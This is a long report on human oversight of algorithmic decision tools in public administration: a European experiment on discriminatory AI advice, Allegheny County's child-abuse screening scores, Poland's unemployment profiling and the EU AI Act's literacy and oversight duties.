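In the summer of 2023, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals from the same two countries each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and picked one person from each pair to hire or lend to. The researchers assigned 460 to decide without AI, 474 to use the fair system and 477 to use the generic one. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose added numbers quickly or repaid generously, so their decisions had small but real consequences for themselves and the applicants.

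Before making any choices, users of the generic system read that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Users of the fair system read that relying on it ensured they would not discriminate. Both groups learned that they could disregard the advice and answered a comprehension question about whether the system discriminated.

The screen made the discrimination even more obvious. It showed a grade for each characteristic, from two minuses to two pluses, and an overall grade for each applicant. In one sample pair, both applicants were German and had the same grades for education, income and interview, but the man had a plus for being male and the woman a minus for being female. He also had a slightly better grade for age. His overall grade was a plus, while hers was a minus. Ama Boateng's reviewer at the Dutch benefits office, by contrast,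 could not see that her nationality had raised her risk score.

Even so, the professionals followed both systems equally often. Gaudeul and colleagues had predicted that they would follow the fair one more. Users also rated the two systems as equally fair, although the researchers had told them plainly which one used gender and nationality.

The experiment did not test whether the warning had any effect, because every user of the generic system received it. Testing that would have required another group who used the same system without the warning. That group might have followed the system more often, since its advice led to better-performing applicants. The experiment does show that this warning was not enough to make professionals treat discriminatory advice more cautiously than advice they believed to be fair.

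The professionals also relied so little on the systems' advice that a warning had little reliance to reduce. Even when a system rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), an early summary by the unit behind the experiment, reports that people "largely ignored AI advice". The Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stresses that they were just as likely to follow either system. Both statements are true, but the second could give the impression that people relied heavily on the discriminatory system.

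The warning may also have failed because many participants saw little wrong with what it described. When the researchers asked whether it was acceptable in this survey to choose an applicant by gender or nationality, the average answer fell between "rarely" and "sometimes". Only 17 per cent had rated gender as irrelevant to their choice, and only 10 per cent nationality. Telling such people that a system may lead them to discriminate gives them no reason to act on the warning. A useful warning to officials would also have to explain what the law forbids and what to do when the system's grade depends on a forbidden characteristic.

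Professionals who said they had relied on the system were no more likely to follow its recommendations than those who said they had not. An agency that evaluates a course by asking officials whether they now treat outputs more critically could therefore get a misleading answer, and the officials' decisions would be better evidence.

### What happened to women and Italians

The systems' advice still affected whom the professionals chose, even though they followed it so little. Without AI, a woman had about a 54 per cent chance of being chosen over an otherwise similar man, although 51 per cent of all the professionals had said beforehand that they preferred men.

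With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared, while the generic system pushed decisions further towards men. Gaudeul and colleagues state in their shorter conference paper that the generic system produced discrimination against women, but the results in the full report show this reversal among male users. Across all users, the generic system narrowed the gap between men and women because its bias towards men partly offset the professionals' initial preference for women. An auditor who looked only at the totals could conclude that the discriminatory system had made selection fairer.

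Biases did not offset each other in the same way for nationality. Professionals who used the generic system were less likely to choose Italian applicants than those who decided alone. Italian professionals showed no bias against Italians when they decided alone, but they chose fewer of them with the generic system. German professionals favoured Germans when they decided alone, and they still did with the fair system. That system left out nationality, but they could still take it into account because they saw each applicant's nationality on the screen.

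Gaudeul and colleagues also tested a theory by the economist T. A. Khan that accurate, unbiased advice might make biased people discriminate more. Suppose a manager will hire a woman only if she is at least two points better than the competing man. Her true quality is 7 and his is 6. Accurate software shows the manager a one-point difference, so he hires the man. Without software, he might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire her. Better information would help him act on his prejudice more consistently. The experiment did not support this theory. Professionals who said they preferred women or Italians did choose them more often, but these preferences influenced their choices about as much with either system as without one.

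The model was "fair" only in the sense that the researchers had removed gender and nationality from the data. They first tried to protect both by giving some training examples more weight than others, but this did not work well enough for the two together. Income and education remained in the data, and either could act as a proxy. By this standard, the risk profile that DUO used to choose students for home visits would also count as fair, despite its effect on students with a migration background.

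The researchers' assurance that the fair system kept users from discriminating was therefore too strong. It could be true of direct discrimination through the software's own use of gender or nationality, but the system could still discriminate indirectly, and users could still discriminate in their own decisions. An agency that gives its staff a similar assurance may discourage them from looking for either problem.

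### Employers' interests and missing guidance

After the experiment, the researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals for an hour each, and seven of them later joined group workshops. The interviewees generally saw themselves as representing their employer and were reluctant to challenge its guidelines. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One banker asked whether he should take the applicant's perspective or the bank's, then said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most did not know whether their company had any organised way of preventing discrimination, especially by AI systems.

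The interviews covered only thirteen volunteers, all from the private sector, and cannot explain the choices of 1,411 people. Public officials have no shareholders and owe every applicant a lawful decision. But public bodies have interests of their own, and the Dutch benefits office had a savings target that worked against careful review. A caseworker who has learned to recognise discrimination may still defer to what she thinks her managers want. An agency can reduce that risk by stating in writing that discrimination is a reason to override a recommendation, even when following it would save money or time.

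The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override. They believed that they could judge individual cases better than software, particularly when they had to weigh several characteristics together or when an interview revealed something that the data did not. In the experiment, however, the applicants they chose performed no better than applicants picked at random, although they had little opportunity to use such skills because they never met the applicants and saw only a few facts about each. Workshop participants asked for feedback on whether their decisions and the system's recommendations had turned out to be right. Without it, they could not learn when to trust their own judgement over the software's.

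Gaudeul and colleagues recommend override guidelines, reviews of override decisions, and data that let decision-makers see their own performance and biases. Reviewing overrides is especially sensible because it could reveal favouritism. The EU Policy Lab adds training on how to manage AI tools. These proposals respond to problems seen in the experiment, but the researchers did not test them. The professionals received an explanation of the system and a few comprehension questions but no training, and the Dutch participants received no training either.

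Simple guidance for the sample pair of applicants could have told users to disregard the overall grade, cover the rows for gender and nationality, and compare the remaining rows. That would have removed the most obvious discrimination from the advice, but not any proxies in those rows.

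## Caseworkers who overrode the system and caseworkers who did not: Pennsylvania and Poland

The professionals in these experiments made choices in a survey and would not have to explain them to a supervisor. Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and job-centre counsellors in Poland used algorithmic outputs on real cases. The screeners declined to investigate about a third of the cases that their software labelled for investigation, while the counsellors changed fewer than 1% of the categories their software proposed.

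### One number for a whole family

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reporting suspected child abuse or neglect. A call screener decides whether to "screen in" a report, which sends a social worker to investigate the family, or to screen it out. Since August 2016, screeners have also seen a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. According to the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the tool was the first of its kind in child welfare.

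De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe how the first version worked. It searched the county's records on everyone connected with a report, including earlier child-welfare cases, benefits, criminal justice and mental health. One statistical model estimated the chance that the authorities would later remove a child from home, and another estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again. The software turned each estimate into a score from 1 to 20. The screener saw only the highest score that any child in the case received from either model.

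Suppose a teacher reports that nine-year-old Dana Reed often comes to school hungry. Dana scores 9 for risk of removal from home and 12 for risk of another report. Her teenage brother scores 19 and 15, so the screener sees 19, the highest of the four scores. Because one of the removal scores is at least 18, the case is also labelled "mandatory screen-in". The label is misleading, since the screener can still screen the case out if her supervisor approves.

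The screener has heard the teacher's account, while the models use only the county's records. She may know that Dana's mother lost her job last week and has already asked for help with food. She can also open the records and read the details of the brother's history.

The county has described the score in different ways. Its current page refers to the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", an older version of the page refers to future involvement with child welfare services, and Allegheny County (2019) refers to later placement in foster care. Placement is the most precise of these descriptions, and it is a decision the authorities make. The score therefore partly predicts the decisions of the screener's own colleagues and can reproduce any racial bias in them. Any course for screeners should explain this, because it is not clear from the word "harm".

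### When the scores were wrong

After the launch, a fault made some scores wrong. Database queries sometimes returned zero for families that did have a history, and the software calculated their scores from the false zeros. Most scores were still correct or close to it. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores that screeners saw with the scores they should have seen. The researchers excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate and reports about families already under investigation. That left 11,802 reports on which a screener had a real choice.

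Screeners clearly used the tool. After its launch they chose different reports to screen in, although the share stayed at about 45 per cent, probably because the county investigated as many as its staff could handle. Among cases that a correct calculation would have labelled mandatory, the share they screened in rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

The caseworkers also often departed from the system. They screened in 66 per cent of the cases that showed the mandatory label and 57 per cent of those that showed it only because of the fault, even though screening out a case required a supervisor's approval.

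Screeners were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, and around 30 per cent of the rest. The investigations supported their choices. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range. Scores that were too high made less difference to screeners' decisions, except at the very top of the scale. This may be because missing an abused child is worse than making an unnecessary visit, but it also means that some families were investigated because of the software's errors.

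These results don't prove that screeners noticed the fault. A screener who read the family's records, saw three earlier cases and decided to investigate would have overridden a low score without asking why it was low. The comparison also treats the properly calculated score as the right answer, although it could be wrong about a particular child. Even so, the study is stronger evidence than a laboratory task with invented applicants, because the staff were handling real reports of abuse and did not know that anyone would later compare their decisions with corrected scores.

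De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners did well partly because they could still see the original records and had time to read them. The screeners had also learned to assess reports before the tool existed. Fewer screeners have that experience each year, as the county replaces them with people who have always worked with a score. The researchers could not test whether newer staff would do as well. A course could give recruits some of the same experience by having them assess old reports using only the call and the records, before they see any scores.

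The tool gave screeners no reasons for its scores. A list of reasons might have exposed the fault, because a screener would have seen a zero beside a family she knew well. But the list might also have seemed so complete that she would not have opened the records.

### Black and white children

Cheng and colleagues used the county's data to ask whether screeners made the tool's effects more or less unequal. They estimated that the score alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children screened in, while screeners using the tool produced a gap of 9. The county then told them that some identification numbers in their data were wrong and supplied a better dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) and found gaps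 of 17.9 and 7.1 points.

The table gives the corrected figures. The third row assumes the county investigates every child the tool rates as high risk, and the fourth assumes it investigates only children with the mandatory label.

| Who or what decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
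| Screeners using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone, all high-risk children | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Score alone, mandatory label only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The screeners prevented the tool from making the existing gap much wider, but they did not noticeably narrow it. Stapleton and colleagues compare them with the rule in the third row, which would have led to many more investigations than the screeners ordered. A different cut-off would have produced a different gap, but the much stricter rule in the fourth row would also have produced a wider gap than the screeners did, so the choice of cut-off is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

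A smaller gap does not show that screeners chose the right children. In the original data, the score alone seemed more accurate than the screeners, by 51.0 to 46.5 per cent, but in the corrected data it appeared less accurate, by 48.4 to 50.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is better. Accuracy is hard to measure here because an investigation can change the outcome that the tool predicts, for instance when a family gets help and the child stays at home. Screeners also have a different aim from the tool, since they are deciding whether a report needs a visit now, not whether a court will remove the child next year.

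An algorithmic tool can also reduce racial disparities in caseworkers' decisions. *Better Together?* reports an American field trial in which workers with access to a tool investigated Black children less often than workers without one. The estimated difference was 13 percentage points, though the estimate is imprecise. Among children with low risk scores, access to the tool reduced the racial gap. A trainer who told every child-protection office that human judgement makes a score fairer would therefore be wrong about some of them.

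### Objections to the Allegheny tool

Much of the criticism concerns choices that designers made before any screener saw a score. *Allegheny County DHS Decisions & Policies Regarding Rights, Services and Protections*, a website about the county's human services department, lists several examples. The American Civil Liberties Union has argued that policy hidden in the algorithm threatens families, and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group has argued that data analysis confirmed the tool's bias. The Associated Press reported that the tool had attracted scrutiny from the US Justice Department and that it might flag parents with disabilities.

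Showing the highest score in the family is a policy choice of this kind. In a family with five children, any of ten estimates can raise the number on the screen, so a large family has more chances of a high score than a small one. Using mental-health records is another such choice, because it can raise the score of a parent who sought treatment. Screeners can allow for these choices only if they are told about them.

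The county was still using the tool in October 2026. It cites an ethical review by two outside academics, who found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier methods.

### Three profiles for unemployed people

In 2014 Poland's employment service introduced software that sorted unemployed people by their supposed "employment potential". Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe its 24-item questionnaire in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The software filled in eight items from existing records, including age, sex, education and disability, and a counsellor completed the other 16 during an interview. The software then calculated the person's "distance from the labour market" and "job readiness" and proposed one of three profiles.

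Profile I was for people who could probably find work with little help. Profile II was for those who needed more support, and it gave access to the widest range of services. Profile III was for people the system rated as furthest from employment. They could join only a few special programmes, which job centres rarely ran. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, 2 per cent of those profiled were in profile I, 65 per cent in profile II and 33 per cent in profile III.

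Suppose a job seeker has lost his flat and sleeps at a shelter. The counsellor asks what makes it difficult for him to take up work, and he tells her that employers want an address. She has to choose from 22 answers, none of which is homelessness. The ministry has advised her not to show him the list. One real counsellor told the researchers that in such cases she ticked "too much competition". Another workaround was to put a homeless person in profile III whatever the score.

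The formula itself was poor. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found in *Are the Algorithms Misleading?* that the data were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to assumptions made in advance. The ministry had wanted about 60 per cent of people in profile II and 20 per cent in each of the others, and the designers adjusted the formula to produce those shares in a pilot. Zając's profile therefore depended partly on how many people the ministry was prepared to help.

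Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the system could lead to discrimination, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. The scoring rules treated women differently from men, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III. Counsellors could see that the questionnaire recorded sex and disability, but the ministry kept the scoring rules secret until a court ruled against it in 2016. Without the rules, counsellors could have suspected discrimination from the questions but could not have worked out how many points being a woman added to someone's score.

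### Why counsellors left the profiles alone

Early ministry figures showed that counsellors changed only 0.58 per cent of profiles. Later figures were higher but still below 4 per cent. Yet 49.3 per cent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so many of them knew how to do it and were sometimes willing to.

Counsellors could accept the proposed profile without explanation, but had to type a justification to change it. The software displayed a green warning that it recorded all changes, which the ministry could later inspect. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but also feared trouble with supervisors if someone questioned a change. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres described profiling as useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted changes to it, so their acceptance of the profiles probably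 did not reflect confidence in the software.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, and that some worked around it without openly correcting it. They had many chances to do this during the interview. If Zając says he would commute three hours a day for a good wage, the counsellor can record him as ready to commute or not. Her choice affects the profile, but the override statistics will show only whether she accepted the result.

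Workarounds can help or harm a client, and nobody can review them. The ministry's training materials made harm more likely by portraying unemployed people as potential cheats. In them, the ministry advised counsellors that they could change a profile when a client's attitude seemed not to match his answers. This encouraged overrides based on impressions, which may rest on stereotypes of the kind that the Dutch surname experiment tried to detect. Telling counsellors to override less often would have been no better. They needed to know what evidence justified a change, such as a document or a fact the questionnaire didn't cover.

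### The constitutional ruling

Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the scheme in court. The Constitutional Tribunal (2018) held unanimously that parliament could not simply leave the minister to decide how job centres assigned profiles, because the rules determined which personal data the centres collected. The tribunal gave the government 12 months before the provision lapsed. Poland abolished the profiling system in 2019.

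The judgment did little for the right to challenge a profile, because the tribunal held that the constitution did not require a separate appeal against one. The minister had argued that an appeal body would have to assess an interview that nobody had recorded. This was an argument against the system itself, since a manager checking a counsellor's work would have had no record either. People could ask for a new profile, but they still would not see the possible answers to the questions they were asked.

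### Working conditions in the two offices

Time was probably the most important difference. Allegheny's screeners could read a family's records before deciding. Poland had an average of 234 unemployed people per counsellor in 2014, and the average profiling interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took no more than four minutes, or about 15 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. If a course had taught counsellors to spend five extra minutes checking doubtful answers, the average interview would have roughly doubled in length. The reform had also given job centres new duties without solving their staff shortage.

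Both groups had information that the software lacked. The screener had information from the call, and the counsellor met Zając in person, often in a shared office where other people could hear. The screener could also compare the score with detailed records that she had not entered herself. In Poland, however, the counsellor had just chosen most of the answers used to produce the profile, so if she misunderstood Zając, the error would affect both the profile and her check of it.

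The screener and the counsellor also ran different risks when they departed from an output. A screener needed her supervisor's approval to override a mandatory case. This was a barrier, but it also meant that two people shared responsibility if the decision turned out badly. A Polish counsellor who changed a profile put her own justification on record, but she risked almost nothing by accepting a wrong one, since the unemployed person could not appeal. The software could have asked for a short reason whether she accepted or changed the profile, or managers could have reviewed a random sample of accepted profiles as well as the changed ones.

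Feedback on decisions was incomplete in both places. When Allegheny County screens in a report, an investigation shows whether the family needs services. When it screens one out, nobody visits, and the county may discover a mistake only if someone calls again. In Poland, people in profile III received so little help that job centres could not learn which of them would have benefited from more.

Allegheny may not be typical of American child protection. *Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper that uses national data from 2010 to 2023, finds that agencies which adopted screening algorithms did not investigate more cases, but confirmed abuse or neglect in substantially fewer of the cases they investigated. It attributes this to workers under time pressure, who defer to the software by default and stop analysing cases themselves. That fits what happened in Poland. However, a fall in confirmed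 cases is indirect evidence of deference, because it could also reflect changes in what people report or in how strictly investigators judge. In Allegheny, the share of investigated reports that led to a new case rose from 18 to 21 per cent after the launch.

In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that researchers have focused on the mental limitations that make people over-rely on software and neglected their circumstances. Her Polish research identifies policy, organisation, professionalism and technology as four kinds of influence on how staff supervise a system. A course can improve professionalism and explain the technology, but it cannot reduce a caseload of 234 or remove a warning from the screen.

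Training has even less influence over how much help there is to distribute. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, prove that strict ranking can widen the relative gap between groups as resources become scarce, even if everyone of the same rank is treated alike. Suppose two groups of 500 job seekers compete for training places. The rules give top priority to 80 people in the first group and 20 in the second, and everyone else has an equal chance of the remaining places. With 550 places, 58 per cent of the first group and 52 per cent of the second get one. With 100 places, the figures are 16 and 4 per cent. The first group's chances go from slightly better than the second's to four times as good, although every counsellor has applied the rules fairly. Better-trained counsellors might notice the result, but only the people who set the budget or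 the ranking could change it.

### How to read an override rate

Override rates alone are not enough to conclude that Allegheny's screeners used good judgement or that Polish counsellors suffered from automation bias. The following table shows four invented offices that each handle 1,000 cases. In each case, the output is either right or wrong, and an override reverses the output.

| Office | Wrong outputs | Overrides | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs reversed | Wrong decisions left |
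|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 300 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 304 |
| C | 300 | 300 | 270 | 30 | 60 |
| D | 300 | 300 | 90 | 210 | 420 |

Offices A and B both override 1 per cent of outputs. Office A has a very good tool and corrects all its mistakes, while office B overrides a few outputs at random and leaves nearly all the mistakes in place. Offices C and D both override 30 per cent. Office C's staff can recognise a wrong output, but office D's staff cannot and would make fewer mistakes if they accepted every output.

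Even the staff of office B may not have automation bias. They may know that many outputs are wrong but accept them because an override takes ten minutes or annoys a manager. Polish counsellors' low opinion of profiling suggests that this was a large part of why they accepted its outputs. A course on automation bias would teach such staff what they already know.

A high override rate can also have causes unrelated to the quality of the output. An Allegheny screener may believe that a score of 19 is accurate and still screen out the report because another team visited the family last week. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore distinguish between trusting a score and acting on it. Staff in another office may override often because they dislike the software or make exceptions for people they find sympathetic.

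To tell these explanations apart, an agency needs to know what officials would have decided without the output. It can ask them to record a provisional decision on a sample of cases before they see the score. A counsellor who had already chosen profile II is not deferring if the software then proposes the same profile, but she probably is if she switches to profile III as soon as the software proposes it, without any new evidence. The agency should also log changes to the answers that produced the score, so that it does not mistake workarounds for acceptance of the output.

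The agency then needs cases in which it knows whether the output was right. The Allegheny fault provided something close to this by accident, but no agency could ethically insert false scores into live reports of child abuse. It can instead run an exercise with closed cases, altering some of the scores and checking whether staff override the altered ones more often than the correct ones. For live cases, it can ask an experienced colleague to review a random sample, including cases where staff accepted the output and cases where they overrode it, without seeing the score or the original decision.

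Detecting discrimination also requires comparing groups of people with similar cases. Counsellors might change 5 per cent of profiles for women and 5 per cent for men, but mostly move the men to a profile with more support and the women to one with less. Override rates alone would not show this, so the agency has to record the direction of each change. It also has to know which group each person belongs to, but many agencies, including the Dutch student-finance agency, keep no records of characteristics such as ethnicity.

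## European Union law: AI literacy and competent human oversight

Polish counsellors could change a profile, but they had little time, guidance or encouragement to do so. From 2 December 2027, the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will require a benefits agency that introduces a high-risk AI system to assign its oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Legislators adopted the Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. A weaker duty to promote AI literacy already covers every organisation that uses AI in its work. Data protection law also restricts decisions that software makes alone, and the EU Court of Justice has applied that restriction to scores that people follow almost automatically.

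### Article 4 before and after July 2026

AI literacy means the skills and knowledge needed to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks and possible harm. Article 4 of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025 to providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. The original text required them to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this requirement on 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

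If an inspector visited the agency that gave Leila Haddad a fraud score of 78, he could now ask what it had done to help her caseworker learn, whereas the old wording of Article 4 would have let him ask whether the caseworker knew enough to question the score. If the caseworker had taken a decent course and still failed the final test, that alone would not mean the agency had broken Article 4. The agency would find it harder to defend itself if it had seen the results and done nothing.

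Both versions require organisations to consider what their staff already know, the context in which the system is used and the people it is used on. An agency that showed the same half-hour video to its press office and its fraud team would therefore struggle to defend that choice. Article 4 comes closest to addressing discrimination when it refers to the people affected. This gives the agency a reason to teach caseworkers how a fraud model treats tenants with several employers or an immigrant background, but does not explicitly require it to do so.

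National authorities began to supervise the literacy duty on 2 August 2026, as the law firm Reed Smith notes. The duty's earlier, stricter wording had lapsed six days before, so no authority ever enforced it under the Act. According to the National Law Review, the European Commission's *AI Literacy*, question-and-answer guidance that predates the amendment, told organisations to record the measures they took but did not require an external certificate. Penalties depend on national law, and each country decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies. Many countries were not ready to enforce anything. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), by the data policy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, found that only a few had notified the Commission of their supervisors' contact point.

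### Why legislators softened the duty

Legislators wrote in the European Union regulation that a strict AI literacy duty did not suit every organisation and created an extra burden, particularly for smaller enterprises. They added that literacy should be a strategic priority whether or not the law requires it. The argument about burden is reasonable for a bakery that answers emails with a chatbot, but much weaker for a national tax authority, which has a training department and serves people who cannot go elsewhere. Legislators could have kept the stricter wording for public bodies.

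A better argument for the change is that nobody had defined a "sufficient level" or agreed how to measure it. An agency that had to prove its staff had reached it might well have chosen an easy quiz about definitions that showed little about whether a caseworker opens the employer's letter before suspending Haddad's rent money.

The Commission's original proposal went further in loosening the AI literacy duty than the final law. The European Policy Centre's *AI literacy is not a luxury* objected that the proposal would make the duty voluntary and shift the work to the Commission and national governments. It also argued that people need this knowledge to keep control over AI and remain accountable for its use. Legislators answered part of this objection by keeping a binding duty. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomed the result as a pragmatic adjustment, although AI Campus is a learning platform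 and has an interest in a law that increases demand for courses.

For high-risk systems, the loss is mostly temporary, because a different article will eventually require overseers to have actual competence. The loss matters more for everyday tools outside that category, because a caseworker who uses a general chatbot to draft letters to claimants may never come under a training rule stricter than the new Article 4.

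In return for the softer duty, the Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, and the AI Board, which brings together representatives of the member states, must adopt recommendations with common objectives. Article 4 sets no deadline for either. The Commission's AI Office has kept a public repository of literacy practices since February 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that copying one does not create a presumption of compliance.

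The recommendations must take account of European competence frameworks. The regulation's preamble mentions two, one for citizens in general and one for primary and secondary schools. Neither is designed for officials who decide whether to stop someone's rent support, so if the Board relied heavily on them, its objectives would be too general for caseworkers. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026), a policy brief for the think tank interface, offers a more useful starting point. It proposes three tiers of literacy, according to how a person uses AI and what the consequences are. On that basis, Haddad's caseworker would need far more training than a colleague who uses AI to tidy meeting notes.

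### Which systems count as high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists sensitive uses of AI, including employment, education, law enforcement, migration, the administration of justice and access to essential services. Access to essential services covers software that helps a public authority decide who is eligible for benefits. Providers can exclude a system from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, but they must first document their assessment, which national authorities can ask to see. A provider might claim this exemption for a tool that only summarises claimants' letters. An authority should examine such a claim closely, as the half-true summary of Haddad's file shows.

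Some software that officials use may not count as AI under the Act, which covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. The risk profile that the Dutch student-finance agency used for home visits discriminated against thousands of students, but it may well fall outside this definition because it was a fixed list of criteria and points that people had written. An agency that trained only users of software labelled "AI" would leave out staff who need the same skills.

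### What an overseer must be able to do

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up edition of the Act, gives the current wording of the articles on oversight. Article 14 mainly places a duty on providers, who must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things.

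Haddad's caseworker would have to understand what the fraud model can and cannot do, well enough to notice an anomaly such as a sudden run of flags on people whose employers paid them twice in March. She would also have to stay aware of automation bias, interpret a score of 78 correctly, and be able to disregard or reverse the score in any particular case. Somebody must also be able to stop the system safely. For a model that serves a whole agency, this will probably be a manager, who needs training too.

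Automation bias is the only human failing that Article 14 mentions. Because the article leaves out algorithm aversion and selective adherence, a course that followed it closely could make officials more sceptical of algorithmic outputs without teaching them to check whom they give the benefit of the doubt. Awareness alone may also not change what officials do. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who had read a warning about a discriminatory system still followed it as often as a fair one.

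The five abilities do not include recognising discrimination, although the article's general aim is to reduce risks to fundamental rights, which include equal treatment. Article 13 helps to fill this gap by requiring the provider's instructions to state the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups of people. An agency should insist on those figures before it buys a system, because caseworkers cannot work them out from individual files.

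For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database, Article 14 also requires that two people with the necessary competence, training and authority separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The exception therefore covers much of the public sector's likely use of the technology, including uses where a wrong match could lead to an arrest.

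### Competence, training, authority and support

Article 26(2) requires the deployer, here the agency, to choose an overseer who has the necessary competence and training. This is stricter than Article 4 because it concerns the overseer as well as the agency's efforts. If Haddad's caseworker has a certificate but still reads a score of 78 as a 78 per cent chance of fraud, she has the training but lacks the competence.

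Authority and support are separate requirements that no course can supply. The Act does not define support, but it should include enough time, access to the original documents and someone to ask. Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. It therefore sets no minimum training hours or maximum caseload, and a job centre with 234 unemployed people per counsellor would not break a numerical limit.

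A caseworker's doubts can create legal duties for the agency. If the agency has reason to think that a system poses a risk to fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the supervisory authority and suspend the system's use. It must also report "serious incidents", which the Act defines to include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Discrimination can be such a breach. A caseworker who suspects that the model flags one neighbourhood too often therefore needs to know whom to tell, and that person needs access to figures that could confirm the suspicion.

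The agency must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Six months of logs may be too little to compare how officials treat small groups of claimants. An agency that wants to make such comparisons should decide in advance how long it needs to keep the logs and check whether data protection law allows this.

### Assessing the effect on groups

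Article 27 requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must describe how and how often the agency will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, and what specific risks they face. It must also cover human oversight and what the agency will do if a risk materialises, including how people can complain. The agency sends the results to the supervisory authority and updates the assessment when circumstances change. Since the 2026 amendment, it can reuse relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment, which saves work but could lead it to treat discrimination as a privacy question.

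A good assessment would give trainers much of their syllabus. If the agency's lawyers conclude that the fraud model is likely to misjudge people with irregular wages, caseworkers should see examples of those errors in training. The assessment is weaker on oversight, because the agency has to describe its oversight but need not test it. The agency could write that trained staff review every flag, yet never check whether those reviews correct any errors.

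Some agencies cannot assess an AI tool's effect on ethnic groups because they hold no data on ethnicity, which EU law treats as especially sensitive. A new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026, allows providers and deployers to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The legislators gave the example of a scoring tool for permits or licences that could shut certain groups out of public services. The safeguards include pseudonymising the data, strictly controlling access to it, and deleting it once the agency has corrected the bias.

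Caseworkers would not normally see these data, so analysts and lawyers are the ones to train for this task. They must first show that other data, including anonymised data, would not be enough. The Dutch student-finance agency might have failed that test, since aggregate figures from the national statistics office eventually revealed its profile's effect. Article 4a also does not oblige deployers to look for bias, so an agency can choose not to investigate unless another duty requires it.

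### A right to an explanation, and when each duty begins

Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of a decision based on the output of an Annex III system, except one used in critical infrastructure, if the decision has a legal or similarly serious effect that the person considers harmful. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right also applies to decisions that are not fully automated, so Haddad could use it even if a caseworker had weighed the score carefully. The caseworker would have to say what the score contributed, not just that "our software identified a discrepancy", and why the employer's letter did not settle the matter, which she can do only if she has read the letter.

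It is not entirely clear when this right starts to apply. The Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's third chapter, which contain the rules for classifying high-risk systems and Articles 13, 14, 26 and 27. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on its face it has applied since 2 August 2026. An agency could argue that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply in December 2027. It could also rely on the transitional rule for older systems. An agency can avoid this dispute by giving the explanation.

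Legislators postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The dates below come from the amended Act and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

| Duty or permission | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 4, original literacy duty | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 4, softer literacy duty | 27 July 2026 |
| Article 4a, sensitive data for detecting bias | 27 July 2026 |
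| Article 86, explanation of decisions | 2 August 2026, subject to the arguments above |
| Articles 13, 14, 26 and 27 for Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Compliance deadline for older high-risk systems that public authorities use | 2 August 2030 |
| Compliance deadline for AI in certain large EU databases | 31 December 2030 |

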